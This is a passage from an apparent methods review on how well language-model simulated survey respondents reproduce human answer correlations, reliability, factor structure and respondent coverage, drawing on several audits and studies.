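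In half of the settings, consistency within the conversation alone produced much stronger correlations than all sources together produce in the human data. This supports the expectation that showing a model its earlier answers can push correlations too high, but two settings fell below the human level and two were close to it. Correlations from the few dozen runs that Libovický recommends are also noisy, and noise inflates both their strength and their distance from the human correlations, so small differences in the table mean little.

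### Life stories in place of short descriptions

Thin descriptions are one source of wrong correlations, and *Anthology* is an attempt to replace them with something richer. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had language models write about 10,000 first-person life stories and then used the stories as descriptions of respondents. The method has four steps:

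1. Ask a model an open question, "Tell me about yourself", many times and keep the answers. One story is by a person in their sixties who grew up poor in the backwoods and sometimes went to school hungry.
2. Put demographic questions to the model with each story in view. A story may not mention income, so the model answers each question several times, which gives a probability for each option.
3. Match stories to the participants of a real survey. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities that the story's author has each of the participant's traits. Greedy matching gives each participant the best story, even if someone else already has it. Maximum weight matching uses each story at most once.
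4. Add the participant's traits to the story and ask the survey questions in sequence, with earlier answers left in view.

Moon and colleagues used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, because chat models gave short, evasive life stories and overly positive answers. The tests covered six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys: wave 34 on biomedical and food issues, wave 92 on political types, and wave 99 on artificial intelligence and human enhancement.

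The correlation score is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the simulated matrix Σ_V and the human matrix Σ_H:

d = ‖Σ_V − Σ_H‖_F.

The distance between two correlation matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding cells. The correlations between questions are calculated across individuals. The table compares greedily matched life stories with two standard prompts: a short biography, and a list of questions and answers about the person's background.

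| Model and description | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, biography | 1.107 | 1.073 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 70B, questions and answers | 1.183 | 1.032 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3 70B, life story | 1.070 | 0.973 | 0.765 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, biography | 1.075 | 0.851 | 1.092 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, questions and answers | 1.008 | 0.911 | 1.086 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, life story | 0.851 | 0.981 | 0.951 |
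| Two halves of the human sample | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.327 |

With seven questions, a distance of 1.07 corresponds to a typical error of 0.17 in each correlation, compared with 0.06 between the human halves. Life stories did better than both standard prompts in five of the six comparisons, though for Llama they improved on the better standard prompt by only 0.3% to 6%. All the distances were about two to three times the distance between the human halves.

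Moon and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27% in this score. That figure is the difference between greedy matching (1.070) and random assignment of stories (1.362), for Llama on wave 34, divided by the smaller number. Measured as a reduction from the random-assignment score, it is 21%. For Mixtral, random assignment had the lowest distance of the three matching methods, at 0.814. Results for stories written to fit a given participant's demographics were even less predictable. With Mixtral, these stories scored 0.531 on wave 92, close to the human floor, and 1.422 on wave 99, the worst result on that survey. The life stories may help, but the evidence is weak because there are so few questions.

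A second measure in the same study, Cronbach's alpha, suggests that the models' correlations were too weak. Alpha rises as answers to a set of questions correlate more strongly. On waves 34 and 99 it was 0.784 and 0.830 for the human participants, and lower for every model and every kind of description. Base models may therefore err in the opposite direction from the chat models in Bang and colleagues' study, whose answers on different issues were too strongly correlated. However, the two studies also differ in their questions and descriptions.

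Researchers have since built the method into a survey platform, *Anamnesis* (2026), which stores indexed life stories, balances them to match a target population and collects answers to any set of questions.

### Predicting one attitude from another

Asking a model about the relationships themselves gives a more favourable result. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) surveyed 376 US adults on 64 statements about topics from climate to crime. Many attitudes on dissimilar topics were correlated. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

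They then told GPT-4o how a person had responded to one statement and asked it to predict that person's response to another. They did this for every ordered pair of statements and each of the five possible responses, which took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they correlated the responses in the prompts with the predictions. Across the 2,016 pairs, these correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.80.

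GPT-4o could have done this by relying on similar wording between statements. To test for that, Ma and Powell measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The agreement was still 0.77 among pairs with little similarity, so the model evidently has information about which opinions Americans tend to combine, even when the statements are not much alike.

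The sizes of the predicted correlations were wrong. The human correlations formed a single hump between −0.65 and 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Much of this difference is explained by the design, in which GPT-4o gave one best guess for each prompt, with almost no randomness. If its guess rises steadily from "disagree" to "agree" as the known response does, the correlation is close to 1, even when many real people don't follow this pattern. Repeated sampling and asking for probabilities added little variety.

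Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict each participant's actual responses from three or eight of that participant's other responses. They compared its performance with that of a random forest, a statistical model they trained on the survey data.

| Responses given | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 most similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 most similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
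| 8 dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Chance accuracy was 29.4%. GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey, came within about four points of a model that had seen other participants' answers.

The 0.80 is not directly comparable with persona prompting's 0.158 because the two studies differ in almost every respect. Ma and Powell used a much larger model, gave it a real response instead of a group label, and compared its predictions with correlations between individuals. They also did not simulate a population. Each of their 2,016 pairwise predictions started from a supplied response and was made separately, so the predictions might not fit together in one set of respondents. Just as there is a gap between stating percentages and simulating them, a model may correctly predict which attitudes go together but still generate people who combine them too rigidly.

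*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) provides evidence of that rigidity. The study gave demographic personas to 28 language models and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with the 2024 General Social Survey. It used polychoric correlations, which estimate how closely the continuous attitudes behind the answer categories are related. The simulated answers were substantially more constrained than the human ones: a single underlying dimension accounted for more of the variation, and the smaller dimensions that cut across it in real opinion were missing. Holding demographic traits constant reduced this constraint far more in the models than in people. The models therefore derived too much of a person's outlook from demographics, which is the stereotyping that the second term of the covariance formula captures. This evidence is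 broader than that from any study of one steering method because it covers 28 models and uses correlations across individuals.

### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers are a harder test because they disagree about almost everything and their positions don't fall along a single left–right scale. Simulated averages for such experts can look accurate. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated philosophers of science rated 30 statements, and their average agreement with the statements differed from that of real philosophers of science by only 8.9%.

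*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) also examined both the variety of answers and the relationships between questions. Language models answered 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey as each of 277 philosophers, using online profiles with details such as their specialisms and the university and year of their doctorate. The average variance of the answers to a question was 0.062 among the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated philosophers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten of the questions.

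The models overstated how strongly philosophers' specialisms predict their views. Some of the links they produced were real. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 77.8% of specialists in philosophy of religion endorse theism, far more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average difference in the simulations was 69 points. The models also produced a few links that the survey does not support. In four models' answers, philosophers of biology were on average 43 points more likely than others to hold that personal identity is biological, although the full survey shows no significant difference. The strongest correlation between any background trait and any position was 0.29 in the full survey and 0.93 in GPT-5.1's answers.

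Shi and Haupt also compared the correlations between positions, using principal component analysis to find the combinations of questions that account for the most disagreement. The six largest components explained 22.4% of the variance among the humans and 28% to 34% in the simulations, so the simulated philosophical disagreement was concentrated in fewer dimensions. The models' largest component also tended to group questions on the same topic, such as consciousness, while the humans' largest component combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind.

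Every model matched the individual correlations poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in both sets of figures that Shi and Haupt give, at 0.108 and 0.156. These scores need a large allowance for noise in the human data, because philosophers mostly answered questions in their own fields and 81% of the possible answers are missing. If they had skipped questions at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered any given pair, and a correlation based on ten people can easily be off by 0.3. Even a perfect simulator would then score well below 1. The evidence that the models exaggerate the effects of specialism is firmer, because the full survey confirms it.

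Shi and Haupt achieved a partial improvement by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely than the rejected one. They used 3,434 pairs from 226 philosophers. In each pair, the preferred answer was a philosopher's recorded position and the rejected answer was its opposite, for example "accept" and "reject".

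| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the human spread of correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Agreement on individual correlations (two sets of figures) | 0.064 and 0.072 | 0.083 and 0.079 |
| Average variance of answers | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Divergence from human answer distributions | 5.53 | 8.23 |

The first row shows the improvement that Shi and Haupt emphasise, a fall of 60%. This measure compares how many correlations are strong, moderate or weak, regardless of which questions they link, so swapping the correlations of any two pairs of questions would not change it. Agreement on which questions are correlated barely rose. The answers also became less varied, and on 15 of the questions the trained model gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. Each training pair concerned one philosopher's position on one question, so training could not directly teach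 the model which positions tend to be held together.

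## Psychometric audits of simulated questionnaires

Questionnaires often measure a trait with several items. A scale for work engagement, for example, has items on how energetic, enthusiastic and absorbed people feel at work, and researchers average each person's answers into a single score. Psychometrics, the study of such measurements, has standard tests of whether a scale's items belong together. These tests depend on the joint distribution of the answers.

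### What psychometrics asks of a scale

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. It compares the variance of the separate items with the variance of the total score:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ σᵢ² / σ_T²),

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² the variance of item i and σ_T² the variance of people's totals. If the items are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the items put together and alpha is 0. Positive correlations make the total vary more. Here are the results for four items that each have a variance of 1.

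| Average correlation between items | Variance of the total | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.86 |

Over-correlated answers therefore make a scale look more reliable than it is. Suppose items correlate at 0.3 in real answers and 0.6 in simulated ones. A researcher who wants an alpha of 0.80 uses the simulation to decide how many items to keep, and three seem to be enough, with an alpha of 0.82. When people answer those three items, alpha is only 0.56, and the scale would need ten items to reach 0.80.

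Variance compression alone doesn't change alpha. Halving every answer's distance from the average divides all the variances in the formula by four, so their ratio stays the same.

Alpha also doesn't show whether a questionnaire measures one trait or several. Factor analysis looks for underlying traits that could produce the correlations and gives each item a loading, which is the strength of its link to a trait. *Tucker's congruence coefficient* compares the loadings aᵢ in one sample with the loadings bᵢ in another:

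φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares factor loadings from two samples, equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 counts as a fair match and 0.95 as the same factor. But the coefficient can be high even when the samples order the items differently. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one sample and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other give 0.86, although the item most closely tied to the trait in one sample is the least closely tied in the other. The coefficient is high because all the loadings are positive. A fair test compares it with the values obtained by shuffling the item labels.

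Factor structure matters to anyone who hopes to design a scale without human respondents. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), for instance, describes choosing a new scale's structure from simulated answers before collecting real ones to check it.

Mediation analysis estimates how much of the relationship between two traits runs through a third. Among the employees in the audit described below, those with better attitudes to change at work were more engaged in their jobs, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. In standard deviations, the path from attitudes to engagement was 0.42, and the path from engagement to performance, among people with equal attitudes, was 0.39. Their product, 0.16, is the indirect effect. The total relationship between attitudes and performance was 0.37, so 0.21 did not run through engagement. Everyone answered only once,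 so these figures can't establish causation.

### The Lithuanian audit

*Plausible but Not Valid* ran these tests on 37 language models. The human data came from 263 employees in Lithuania, who answered 68 items in 12 subscales in March and April 2020, during the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. The items covered attitudes to organisational change, engagement with that change, work engagement and work performance. A thesis student collected the data, recruiting people through personal and professional networks. About 76% of the respondents were women and most were under 40, so they do not represent Lithuanian employees in general.

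Each model received the profiles of 100 of these people and answered all 68 items in Lithuanian in one call. No model could recite more than 4.7% of the items, so the models had not memorised the questionnaire.

The audit combines five comparisons with the 263 employees into a Psychometric Similarity Score:

score = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G.

- D is the similarity of the answer distributions for single items, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence.
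- C is the agreement between the human and simulated correlations across all 2,278 pairs of items.
- R is 1 minus the difference in alpha on the attitudes scale.
- M is 1 minus twice the error in the indirect effect, with a minimum of 0.
- G is the share of 96 group differences that have the right direction, reduced if their average size is wrong.

The audit tests factor structure separately. The table shows how the average score changed as the prompt disclosed more about each person.

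| Profile in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, only "a Lithuanian employee" | 0.52 |
| Gender and age | 0.67 |
| Gender, age, role and education | 0.61 |
| Full profile, with length of service, sector, size of employer and two ratings of recent change | 0.70 |
| Full profile and a description of the changes | 0.70 |

More detail helped overall, but not at every step. Rewriting the profile as a paragraph also changed the models' ranking considerably (the two rankings correlated at 0.51), so small differences between models mean little. The remaining results use the full profile.

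| | D | C | R | M | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst model | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Each item drawn independently | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

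The best of 37 language models did about as well as a copula, a statistical generator that used no data from the people it was imitating. The copula did need the answers of 163 other respondents, whereas the language models had only the profiles.

### How much the score can show

The mediation component is a weak part of the score. Independent draws have an indirect effect of about zero, which is only 0.16 from the human value, so they get two thirds of the marks even though they don't contain the relationship. Real people score only slightly higher, because an indirect effect estimated from 100 people is very noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models score zero because they overstate the effect by a factor of four to seven.

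The comparison with the copula also depends on the weights. If only correlations and reliability count, the best language model and the copula both score 0.89. If mediation and group differences get most of the weight, the best model scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70. A copula fitted to all 263 people beat every model under every weighting the researchers tried, but it had an advantage because it was scored on the same people.

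The real respondents' score of 0.89 is also inflated, because those 100 people are part of the reference sample. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026), a companion audit, scored everything against these 100 people alone. A second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 and the copula 0.75, while the best language model, MiniMax M2.7, reached 0.84. Samples of 100 are therefore too small for the total score to rank the best models against real people. The component scores are more informative. For single-item distributions, the second human sample scored 0.99 and no language model scored above 0.90.

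The companion audit also records two errors in the first version of the Lithuanian study. The researchers had not reversed the models' answers to 13 negatively worded items, such as "I usually resist new ideas", and had left the distribution component out of the copula's total. In that version, the best model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 0.714 and the copula 0.688. The figures above include the corrections, which moved GPT-5.4 mini from first place to tenth.

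### Directions and group differences

The models roughly reproduced many relationships. In every model's answers, items from the same subscale correlated most strongly, followed by items from different subscales of one questionnaire and then items from different questionnaires. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was positive for 36 of the 37 models, although its median size was 0.42, compared with 0.16 for humans.

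To measure the effect of single details, the researchers changed one field in each profile and reran the models. The table compares the average shift in the 12 subscales with the difference between the corresponding groups of employees, in human standard deviations.

| Field changed | Shift in the models' answers | Difference among employees |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
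| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.11, not significant |

On average, the models didn't exaggerate the effect of being a manager, unlike the models in Bang and colleagues' study, which overstated the gap between US parties. The effect varied widely between models, from 0.18 to 0.98. The human figure for education is uncertain because only 15 employees had stopped at secondary school.

### Subscales that merge

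In 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, alpha was higher than among the employees, typically by 0.05. The audit attributes this to the models' narrow range of answers. But narrowing alone doesn't change alpha, so the more likely cause is that the models remove the quirks that lead a real person to answer similar items differently.

The subscales were also harder to tell apart in the models' answers. A standard check, the HTMT ratio, divides the average correlation between the items of two subscales by the average correlation within them. A ratio above 0.85 means the two subscales don't measure clearly different things. Four of 12 pairs of subscales (33%) exceeded this limit among the employees, compared with an average of 67% among the models.

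Tucker's coefficient gave mixed results for the factor structure.

| Questionnaire | Average coefficient | Average after shuffling items | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Factor analysis failed to produce a solution for seven of the models, but the others reproduced the structure of work performance well. The coefficient for work engagement is slightly higher, but chance alone would produce most of it.

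One item suggests how a model can make a simulated person too coherent. For "I don't like changes", the models' simulated answers for 30 employees had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the employees' real answers. The simulated answers correlated at −0.72 with a field in the profile, the person's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them. In the real answers of all 263 employees, that correlation was −0.14. The models treated finding the changes irrelevant as a strong sign of disliking change.

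Seeing all 68 items at once may also encourage this kind of consistency. The researchers had five models answer each subscale in a separate call, which shifted the scores, but they did not recalculate alpha or the factors, so the cause of the consistency is still unknown.

### A narrowed scale and a simple classifier

Within each person, answers to the 68 items had a standard deviation of 1.19 points for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones. Real employees chose an end of the scale 27% of the time. The models did so 22 percentage points less often and chose the midpoint 17 points more often.

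Instructing six models to use the whole scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person raised the spread of their answers from 0.82 to 0.99, but agreement with the human correlations fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models three real people's complete answers changed almost nothing. The averaged answers of all 37 models scored 0.56, lower than any individual model, because averaging removes differences between people.

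The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell simulated respondents from real ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The language models' samples had a median AUC of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.97, so all of them were easy to detect. The classifiers couldn't detect the copula's respondents (AUC 0.39).

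This test is sensitive, but it doesn't isolate the joint distribution. The classifiers reached an AUC of only 0.68 on respondents whose answers were drawn independently from the human marginals, even though this removes every relationship between items. They probably recognised the language models mainly by their narrow or shifted answers to single items.

### Predictions and invented pathways

If simulated data are to replace human data, a statistical model trained on them should work on people. The audit tested this with a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement. Trained on 70% of the employees, the regression explained 28% of the variance in performance among the other 30% (R² = 0.28). Trained on simulated answers, its R² averaged −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for everyone.

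Four models matched the human-trained regression, but MiniMax M3, which ranked first overall, scored −0.24. GPT-5.4 mini scored lowest, at −1.79. In its answers, attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.37 among employees, so the regression trained on those answers gave attitudes far too much weight. The test uses a single split of a small sample, and differences of less than about 0.1 between models may be noise.

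The researchers also tested seven mediation paths whose indirect effects were small and not significant in the human data. In the models' combined answers, four of these effects were significant and larger than 0.10. For example, the effect of beliefs about change on task performance through feelings about change was 0.05 among employees and 0.23 in the simulation.

The combined sample had 3,673 simulated respondents, so even small effects would be statistically significant, and the human effects may not be exactly zero. But when the researchers tested each model separately, with about 100 respondents each, the typical model still produced two of the seven effects. Someone exploring such data for causal pathways could easily find some that the human survey doesn't support.

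### Decision models

Decision models, a new kind of language model that appeared in September and October 2026, seem well suited to surveys. They return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. One of them, Jev 1.13, received an employee's profile and an item about planning work to finish on time. It gave the five answers from "never" to "always" probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1%. The expected answer is 3.15, which rounds to 3, "sometimes".

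Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 14 decision models on the same 100 profiles, for a total of $1.27, and compared them with 47 models that write their answers. The decision models' probabilities, averaged over respondents, were much closer to the human marginals than the rounded answers were. The table shows how the rounded answers correlated with one another.

| | Average correlation between items | Correlation within subscales minus correlation between them | Tucker's coefficient |
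|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 employees | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1 |
| The same 100 employees | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Text-writing models, median | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Decision models, range | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.39 to 0.79 |

The decision models' median correlation, 0.28, is close to the human level, but 13 of the 14 models separate the subscales less than people do. An average correlation can hide this difference. For example, if two subscales of two items each have correlations of 0.5 within each subscale and 0.2 between them, the average over the six pairs is 0.3. If all six correlations were 0.3, the average would be the same, but the correlations would no longer distinguish the subscales.

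This happens because a decision model scores each item more or less separately, so only the profile connects a person's answers. The profile mostly shifts all the answers in the same direction. A manager, for example, gets somewhat more favourable answers to nearly every item. Before rounding, a single component accounted for 52% to 85% of the variance in the expected answers, compared with 28% in the employees' answers. Rounding weakens the correlations, which brings their average near the human level but does not restore the subscales.

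Sampling each answer from the model's probabilities makes the marginals more realistic but further weakens the pattern of correlations, as expected with independent draws. Agreement with the human pattern fell for all 14 models, and by more than half for seven of them.

GPT-6 Luna's agreement with the human correlations was 0.57 when it wrote its answers and 0.34 when it was used as a decision model. The two versions also received differently worded profiles, so the output format may not be the only reason for the difference.

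Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trace the problem to the profiles, which are poor predictors of a person's answers. A regression fitted to 163 employees' profiles and answers predicted other employees' answers only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies did. Most of the correlation between real answers must therefore come from differences between people that the profiles don't record. A simulator can reproduce that correlation only by adding such variation itself, and the text-writing models add too much.

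In eight of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than its predecessor, and in five the drop was larger than sampling noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.74 in version 4.8 to 0.61 in version 5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest of the 47 models, at 0.51. Much of the Claude Opus drop comes from the noisy mediation component, and all the models ran with minimal reasoning, which may suit newer ones less. Still, a research team can't assume that upgrading its model will preserve the quality of its simulated sample.

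### Matching the test to the use

Both audits combine many properties into one score. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues instead choose the test according to how a researcher plans to use the data. They compared answers from four language models with those from a 2024 Eurobarometer survey covering all 27 EU countries. The profiles were more detailed than the Lithuanian ones and included life satisfaction, financial difficulties and trust in institutions. Three scores, each an average of five to eight items, measured general attitudes to AI, its perceived effects at work, and specific workplace uses such as automated dismissal.

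| Planned use | What has to match | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting or filling in a person's answers | The same person's real answers (predictive validity) | Correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Reproducing the range of opinion | The average, spread and shape of the distribution (distributional validity) | Spread of 38% to 133% of the human level |
| Comparing groups or countries, or finding predictors | Relationships between scores and background (substantive validity) | Country averages correlated with the real ones at 0.19 to 0.73 |

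A random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, predicted individuals better than any language model when trained on real answers to the same survey, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.54. But its predictions had only about half the spread of the human data, because it predicts averages for similar people. It would therefore be the better choice for filling in missing scores, but would not show well how much opinion varies.

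The substantive results were the most encouraging. For each model and score, at least seven of the ten background traits that best predicted the simulated score were also among the top ten for the real one. The models mostly ranked age and education groups in the right order on the two broader scores. They were much less accurate about the size of the differences between groups, and overstated the education differences by a factor of 1.1 to 3.4. The Lithuanian audit found no such exaggeration, but it changed only the education field, whereas real education groups also differ in occupation, income and trust.

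*Plausible but Not Valid* arrives at similar advice in a different way. It accepts simulated respondents for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, recommends a statistical generator for calculating sample sizes, and rejects replacing a human sample.

The Eurobarometer tests relate each score to people's backgrounds, but they do not check whether the items behind a score correlate with each other as they do in real people's answers. A researcher planning a factor analysis would have to add that test.

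## Comparisons of whole respondents

Correlations, alpha and factor loadings summarise the columns of the survey table. They can't show whether a simulated row, one respondent's complete set of answers, resembles a real person's row. Kumagae and Kaneko compare rows directly. They treat each respondent as a point whose position depends on all of that person's answers, then measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one.

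### The respondent coverage gap

Their measure starts from the Gower distance, which averages the differences between two people over all the questions that both of them answered:

d(u, v) = (1/M) Σ dₘ(uₘ, vₘ),

where u and v are the two people's answers and M is the number of questions. For ordered options, dₘ is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For unordered options it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose two people choose 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, belong to different religions and vote for the same party. The three differences are 3/9, 1 and 0, so the distance is 0.44.

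The respondent coverage gap then takes five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and simulated people with the same background, for example 100 of each.
2. For each real person, find the distance to the nearest simulated person.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which 95% of the real people do not exceed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 among the real people alone, using each person's distance to the nearest other real person.
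5. Divide the first percentile by the second.

The 95th percentile emphasizes the people the simulation represents worst, without letting one eccentric respondent determine the score. The division is necessary because raw distances depend on the questions and the number of people. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a second real sample would be. The target is 1 rather than 0 because a simulator could reach 0 only by copying the real respondents.

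The off-support ratio reverses the direction of the first distance. It is the 95th percentile of the distances from each simulated person to the nearest real one, divided by the same human-to-human figure. A value above 1 means that some simulated people are unusually far from anyone in the real sample.

### Typical people and impossible people

A small example shows why both ratios are useful. Suppose a city asks six residents whether they would accept hourly parking fees of €1, €2, €3, €4 and €5. Each resident accepts every fee up to a limit, with one resident at each whole-euro limit from €0 to €5. Each resident differs from their nearest neighbour on one answer out of five, a distance of 0.2. With so few people, the largest distance can serve as the 95th percentile.

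| | Answers (Y or N), cheapest fee first | Largest distance, real to simulated | Largest distance, simulated to real | Coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | NNNNN, YNNNN, YYNNN, YYYNN, YYYYN, YYYYY | | | | |
| Bunched simulation | YYNNN three times, YYYNN three times | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scrambled simulation | NYNYN, YNNYY, YYYNN, YYYNN, YYNNN, YNYNN | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

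Everyone in the bunched simulation is a believable moderate, but real respondents who reject every fee or accept every fee have no close counterpart in it. The scrambled simulation has exactly the right number of supporters for each fee, but it includes someone who would pay €2 or €4 and not €1 or €3. The two simulations have the same coverage gap, and only the off-support ratio distinguishes them.

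### Six models on two US surveys

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 ANES (5,453 respondents). They divided the respondents into overlapping cells of at least 100 people who share up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties. This gave 730 cells for the first survey and 603 for the second. For each cell, six language models simulated 100 people with those attributes. The models answered one question at a time, given up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

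To check the measure, the researchers replaced the simulated people with a second group of real people from the same cell. The coverage gap was then 1.001 on the World Values Survey and 1.000 on the ANES. The table gives the average scores for the models and three statistical generators. The two-type mixture sorts people into two classes and draws answers independently within each class.

| | World Values Survey: coverage gap | After correcting percentages | Off-support ratio | ANES: coverage gap | After correcting percentages | Off-support ratio |
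|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws from the marginals | 1.16 | | 0.99 | 1.25 | | 1.08 |
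| Two-type mixture | 1.11 | | 0.96 | 1.14 | | 0.95 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | | 0.95 | 1.09 | | 0.98 |

Before any correction, every model did worse than drawing each answer independently, which preserves no links between answers. On the World Values Survey, Gemini, Gemma and Llama produced respondents who were bunched together, with off-support ratios well below 1. On the ANES, the other three models produced respondents unlike anyone in the real sample.

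The bunched models represent typical people well. With the median in place of the 95th percentile, all three score better than independent draws on the World Values Survey. Their poor scores in the table come from the less typical respondents.

### What improves coverage

The last correction in the table changes simulated answers until every question has the human percentages within each cell. It brought all six models slightly closer to a real sample than independent draws are. The corrected models and the independent draws have the same percentages, so the remaining difference comes from how the answers combine. On the World Values Survey, the corrected models closed between 5% and 20% of the distance from independent draws to a real sample, and the copula closed 74%. The correction may also have hurt the models' results somewhat, because it chooses at random which of several identical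 answers to change, which weakens the links between answers.

Kumagae and Kaneko tried other changes on a subset of the cells, where independent draws scored 1.16 on the World Values Survey and 1.27 on the ANES. Giving the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers lowered Gemma's score on the World Values Survey from 1.21 to 1.11 and Llama's on the ANES from 1.27 to 1.16. These were the only two cases in which a model clearly beat independent draws, and the copula still scored better, at 1.04 and 1.09.

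Stronger models gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 scored 1.20 and 1.26 on the two surveys, better than its nano version. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Flash-Lite on the ANES (1.25) but not on the World Values Survey (1.24). Both stronger models also bunched more, with off-support ratios between 0.69 and 0.84. The researchers changed one setting at a time, so they did not test a stronger model that is given its full answer history, which might do better than either change alone.

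Extra randomness hardly improved coverage. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 on the World Values Survey brought the simulated people only slightly closer to the real people whom the model had missed, lowering the coverage gap from 1.29 to 1.26. It also made the simulated people less realistic, increasing the off-support ratio from 0.81 to 1.09. Generating more simulated people narrowed the coverage gap slowly. With 10,000 of them for every 100 real people, three open-weight models still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13, and the trend suggests that they would need at least half a million to reach 1.

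### A correlation score that missed the problem

Kumagae and Kaneko also applied the correlation score of Williams and colleagues, treating each cell as a group. Independent draws scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, where the split-half ceiling was 0.995. The score uses only group averages, so using it to judge whole respondents would make the independent draws look almost perfect. But these draws leave the worst-represented people 16% farther from their nearest counterpart than a real sample would, as measured by the coverage gap.

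The statistical generators had an advantage in this comparison, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people used for scoring, whereas the language models received only attributes such as age and sex. The researchers say they use the generators as reference points, not direct competitors. They also repeated the test in the larger cells, fitting the generators to 100 other people from the same cell. On the World Values Survey, the copula's score rose from 1.05 to 1.09 and the score for independent draws rose from 1.16 to 1.17, while the language models scored between 1.19 and 1.26. On the ANES, Llama tied with independent draws at 1.27, and all the other language models did worse. Even in this repeated test, the generators had the benefit of human answers to the same questions.

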